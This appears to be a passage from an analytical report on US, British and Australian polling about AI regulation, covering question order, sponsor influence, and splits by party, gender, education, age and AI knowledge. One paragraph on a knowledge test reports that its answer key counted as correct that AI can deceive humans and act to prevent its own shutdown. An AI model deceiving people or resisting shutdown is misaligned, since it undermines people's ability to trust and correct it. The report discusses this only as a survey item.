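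The ban is the twenty-seventh question in the June 2026 questionnaire. Before reaching it, people had answered six questions on testing, reviews and safety standards, and responded to three statements on keeping AI under control. Most had agreed with the statement about controlling smarter-than-human AI before building it, which is close to supporting a ban until a condition is met. Choosing no regulation a few minutes later would have looked inconsistent.

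The change in question order could have contributed to the rise in support for the ban over no regulation, from 48% to 63%. It should have mattered less when people compared the ban with the mandate, because someone worried about losing control of AI could choose either. Support for the ban hardly moved in that comparison. The AI Policy Institute lists "neutral ordering" among its practices but doesn't explain what it did. If it shuffled the questions, most people didn't see them in the published order, and these effects would be smaller. Asking half the sample about the three pairs at the start of the survey would show whether the order affected their answers.

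### What a sponsor chooses to ask

A sponsor can influence a poll through its choice of subjects, even if every question is fair. Six questions in the AI Policy Institute survey of June 2026 mention bioweapons. None mentions a specific benefit of AI, such as finding a new medicine, although several refer generally to innovation or benefits. Respondents who answer every question therefore spend much longer thinking about the harms regulation might prevent than about the benefits it might delay.

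AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list maintained until January 2024, notes which sponsors may have an agenda and calls AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization". Its entries allow a rough check on whether AIPI's stance produced unusually high support for a pause. In June 2023, YouGov found 56% in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. A month later, AIPI's survey found lower support, with 49% in favour of a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, though the two questions were worded differently.

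Other pollsters also found rules more popular than bans before AIPI existed. In a March 2023 survey by Public First, a consultancy, 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one. For an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, the figures were 50% and 23%. The next month, the polling firm Ipsos found 74% support for requiring AI developers to obtain licences or certifications, almost the same as the 73% who chose certification over no regulation in 2025. AI Impacts notes that Public First may have an agenda too, but gives no such warning about Ipsos.

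Sponsors can also choose which results to publish. AI Impacts warns of this for Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities, but not for AIPI. If a pollster ran the same survey five times, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, and published just the highest result, that result would be only about 2.5 points too high on average. Withholding a question because its answers were unwelcome could mislead readers far more, and they could not detect this from the margin of error.

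## Differences by party, age, knowledge and country

In January 2025, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose a ban over a safety mandate, but by 2026 Democrats were more likely to do so. Both times, respondents in each party preferred the mandate to the ban by at least 30 points.

| Survey | Chose the ban over the mandate | Chose the mandate over the ban | Chose the ban over no regulation |
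|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Democrats 16%, Republicans 25% | Democrats 62%, Republicans 55% | Democrats 47%, Republicans 48% |
| House districts, January 2026 | Democrats 26%, Republicans 20% | Democrats 63%, Republicans 65% | Democrats 71%, Republicans 58% |
| June 2026 | Democrats 26%, Republicans 18% | Democrats 64%, Republicans 69% | Democrats 73%, Republicans 56% |

### Whether the party reversal is real

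The June survey had 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026). If weighting costs each party as much precision as it costs the whole sample, they are worth about 196 and 183 interviews. For two groups with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the margin of error on the gap between them is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

which comes to about 8 points here. The gap in support for the ban is also 8 points, so the June survey can't settle the matter by itself.

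The House survey is more useful because it had roughly 880 people from each party. Its 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points and is in the same direction as June's. The AI Policy Institute didn't publish the number of people in each party for its January 2025 survey. If each party made up a third of the sample, the Republican lead of 9 points had a margin of about 7.

Support for the ban went from 9 points higher among Republicans to 8 points higher among Democrats. That 17-point swing has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The party gaps in support for the mandate, 7 points in 2025 and 5 in June 2026, are both small enough that they could be due to chance.

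One possible cause is that AIPI dropped the government board from the mandate. Republicans who dislike government boards would find the mandate more attractive without one, and Republican support for it did rise by 14 points. Democrats who want someone to hold back dangerous models might find the mandate too weak without the board and switch to the ban. But in January 2025, when the mandate still included the board, 74% of each party chose it over no regulation, so the board can't have put Republicans off very much.

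Democrats moved even further on the choice between the ban and no regulation, which never involved a board. Their support for the ban rose by 26 points, compared with 8 points among Republicans. Among respondents who picked a side, support for the ban rose from 70% to 87% among Democrats and fell from 73% to 70% among Republicans. The more favourable split for the ban in June 2026 therefore came mostly from Democrats.

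Politics may partly explain this. The January 2025 survey began the day before Donald Trump took office, and by 2026 "no regulation" may have sounded to Democrats like his policy. AIPI's change of wording and its switch to likely voters could also have affected the parties differently. The events of spring 2026 can't be the cause, because the House survey had already found a 13-point party gap in January 2026.

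The political gap in choosing between the ban and the mandate also depends on whether people are grouped by party or by vote. In June, 22% of Harris voters and 19% of Trump voters chose the ban over the mandate, a gap of only 3 points. When the choice was between the ban and no regulation, the gap between Harris and Trump voters was 16 points, almost the same as between Democrats and Republicans.

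The tables in the AI Policy Institute's June study show Democrats and Republicans 17 points apart when choosing between the ban and no regulation, and 15 points apart when choosing between banning local data centres and allowing them with guardrails. The institute nevertheless calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives 11 points, on export controls, as the widest gap. "Negligible" does fit the choice between a mandate and no regulation, where 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the mandate.

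A survey of a random sample found a wider party gap on a different question. In summer 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Because that question is about the government's record, Democrats who disapprove of Trump have an extra reason to answer critically.

Even so, AI divides the parties less than other subjects do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports how many people thought Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in each of eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were about 10 points wider.

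### Gender and education

In June 2026, 21% of both men and women chose the ban over the mandate. More men than women chose the mandate (70% compared with 62%) because fewer men were unsure.

When the alternative was no regulation, 68% of women and 58% of men chose the ban, while 10% of women and 26% of men chose no regulation. Women made up 64% of the Democrats and 47% of the Republicans, but this explains little of the party gap in support for the ban. If support depended only on gender, it would have been about 64% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans, instead of 73% and 56%.

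Education has the opposite pattern. Among people with and without a college degree, 63% chose the ban over no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety certification, 25% of those without a degree chose the ban, compared with 13% of graduates. This 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points and is wider than the gaps by party, gender or age on the same question.

Graduates may have more faith that rules work, or more experience of jobs where rules work. They may also have read the longer description of the mandate more carefully. The tables don't show which of these explanations is right, but they suggest that people who equally dislike an unregulated industry can disagree about whether safety requirements are enough.

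### Age

Younger voters were much less enthusiastic about government review than older ones, but hardly differed on the ban:

| Choice in June 2026 | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Required or voluntary review | Required 50%, voluntary 28% | Required 74%, voluntary 15% |
| Support or oppose a formal safety review | Support 44%, oppose 35% | Support 74%, oppose 12% |
| Mandate or no regulation | Mandate 75%, no regulation 8% | Mandate 84%, no regulation 4% |
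| Mandate or ban | Mandate 60%, ban 24% | Mandate 68%, ban 21% |

Among voters under 35, 50% support required review, compared with 65% of all voters. The figure for under-35s is based on 215 people and has a margin of error of about 9 points, but the 24-point gap between them and the oldest group is much larger than chance alone would likely produce.

Among people under 35, 75% chose guardrails over no regulation and 50% chose required review, so at least a quarter chose guardrails but not required review. These people may like safety rules but distrust officials, since 35% of those under 35 preferred standards written and checked by companies, compared with 15% of the oldest group.

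Careless answers can't explain most of the 28% support for voluntary review among people under 35. Only 8% of that age group preferred no regulation to a mandate, which suggests that random clicks added at most 8 points.

Other polls disagree on whether younger or older voters are more cautious about AI. In May 2026, Fox News found that 66% of voters under 30 wanted regulation to prioritize protecting the public over innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. Five months earlier, when the choice was between careful development and staying ahead of countries like China, the younger group was more cautious (Balara, 2025). Older voters may worry more about China, so which age group appears more cautious may depend on the alternative the question offers.

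The Annenberg survey found almost no age gap. In summer 2026, 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those aged 65 and over said the government had regulated AI too little. AIPI's opt-in survey found young Americans less keen than older ones on compulsory government review, but this doesn't mean they want AI left alone.

### What people know about AI

Knowing more about AI might lead people to prefer regulation to a pause. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey is the best available check on this, because it tested respondents' knowledge as well as asking them to rate it.

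The test had 16 questions on what AI can already do, such as recommending films and translating text. Bryson Gillette put the 24% of people who got at least 12 right in a high group and the 15% who got fewer than 8 right in a low group. The table gives the three approaches with the most support in several groups.

| Group | Most support | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| High test score | Regulation like medicines | Slow, heavily regulated development | Regulation like software |
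| Moderate score | Slow, heavily regulated development | Regulation like medicines | Regulation like software |
| Low score | Slow, heavily regulated development | Immediate pause | Regulation like software |
| Say they have advanced or expert knowledge | Regulation like medicines | Regulation like software | Slow, heavily regulated development |
| Say they have no knowledge | Slow, heavily regulated development | Immediate pause | Regulation like medicines |
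| Use AI daily | Regulation like software | Regulation like medicines | Slow, heavily regulated development |
| Have never used AI tools | Slow, heavily regulated development | Immediate pause | Regulation like software |

A pause ranked among the three most popular options only for people with little knowledge or experience of AI and some overlapping groups, such as people on low incomes. But those with little knowledge or experience also ranked heavy regulation first, ahead of a pause.

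The published results give these rankings without percentages, so an option that ranks lower in one group could still have more support there. For example, a pause could rank second among low scorers with 55% support and fourth among high scorers with 70%. This is quite possible because high scorers were more restrictive on a related question. Among them, 72% said that developers should never build superhuman AI or should build it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable, compared with 49% of low scorers. Low scorers were also among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 39%.

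There is little sign that knowledge makes people less willing to restrict AI. The Future of Life Institute goes further and says that people with more knowledge "demand tighter safeguards". This is true when knowledge is measured by test scores, but not when people rate their own knowledge. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, a higher share than among people with low test scores.

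The two measures disagree because they identify different people. Among high scorers, 45% called their own knowledge basic and 35% called it working knowledge, so at most 20% claimed to be advanced or expert. Among low scorers, that share could be as high as 28%. People who claim expertise may be confident, use AI daily or work in the industry, all of which could make them warmer towards AI. Some careless respondents may also have claimed expertise they don't have.

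The test is biased because some of its questions cover dangerous AI behaviour. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown, and fewer than half of the respondents got either of these right. Someone who has read about such behaviour gains points on the test and also has a reason to want strict rules. Scores on a test about how chips work or how developers train a model might be less closely linked to support for safeguards.

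Careless respondents would also strengthen the connection, because random answers produce a low score and scattered opinions, including support for both a pause and unrestricted development. The low-scoring group was younger and more Hispanic than the rest of the sample, and Pew found the most bogus answers among young and Hispanic respondents in its own opt-in survey.

These results don't show that learning about AI changes people's views on regulation. High scorers were older, richer and better educated, and any of these differences could affect their views. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read more about it. A pollster could test whether learning changes views by teaching a random half of a sample what current AI systems can do, then asking everyone to choose between banning larger systems and requiring safety certification.

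Experience of using AI seems to matter less than the rankings suggest. In Annenberg's random sample, 63% of heavy users said the government had regulated AI too little, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But heavy users were also less likely to think there was too much regulation (6%, compared with 13% of non-users) and more likely to be satisfied with the amount there was.

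### Britain and Australia

British and Australian pollsters have asked about strict AI rules, but the surveys below didn't make people choose between a ban and mandatory approval.

The British figures come from a YouGov survey for the campaign group ControlAI, which questioned 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025, in the same week as AIPI's American survey. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives these levels of support:

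- 87% for a safety regime for AI development
- 82% for mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute, a government body
- 71% for a licensing regime
- 63% for prohibiting AI that can improve itself
- 60% for prohibiting AI that is smarter than humans

ControlAI's summary doesn't include the survey questions, so it isn't clear what supporters understood "safety regime" to mean. Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, describes it as a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. If that is close to the wording, the policy combines the strict standard of AIPI's ban with the timing of certification. But it wouldn't need a certifier, and licensing is a separate item with 16 points less support.

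British respondents could support as many of these policies as they liked, so the poll doesn't show which they would have picked if they had to choose one. If the percentages all refer to the full sample, at least 47% (87 + 60 − 100) backed both the safety regime and the prohibition, and at least 31% backed both licensing and the prohibition.

For the same reason, the 60% of Britons who supported a ban can't be compared directly with the 20% of Americans who chose one over a mandate that week. The ban in the British poll also covered only AI smarter than humans. The 64% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey who opposed superhuman AI, either altogether or until developers confirm that it is safe, are a closer comparison. By that measure, opinion in the two countries looks similar.

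British opinion on this point may not have changed much before 2025. In October 2023, 60% of respondents to another YouGov poll wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). ControlAI said views didn't differ by party.

Support for regulation looks lower than in ControlAI's figures when research covers everyday uses of AI, such as assessing welfare claims and recognising faces. NatCen, a social research institute, found in 2024/25 that 72% of British adults supported laws on the use of AI and 58% wanted a role for an independent regulator. Everyday uses have little to do with licensing frontier models, so these results don't contradict ControlAI's.

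In Australia, the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,010 adults in January 2026. Respondents chose among strict rules "even if it slows innovation", minimal rules that leave most things to the market, and a balanced approach. Those who chose the balanced approach were then asked which way they leaned.

| | Three options | After people in the middle said how they leaned |
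|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 36% | 69% |
| Balanced approach | 53% | Not offered |
| Minimal rules | 5% | 22% |
| Unsure | 5% | 9% |

Support for minimal rules rose from 5% to 22% when the middle option was removed, even though the wording for minimal rules stayed the same. The 22% is close to the 19% to 24% of Americans who chose the milder alternatives to oversight in AIPI's June survey. Most people in the middle leaned towards strict rules, but about a third leaned towards minimal rules, so a poll that reports only the first question makes light regulation look less popular than it is.

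When all three options were available, support for strict rules had risen from 28% in August 2025 to 36%. The age pattern was similar to the one in AIPI's questions on government review. After the follow-up question, 31% of Australians under 30 favoured minimal rules, compared with 11% of those aged 60 and over. People who used AI were also less likely to say that it was moving too fast (52%, compared with 80% of people who didn't use it).
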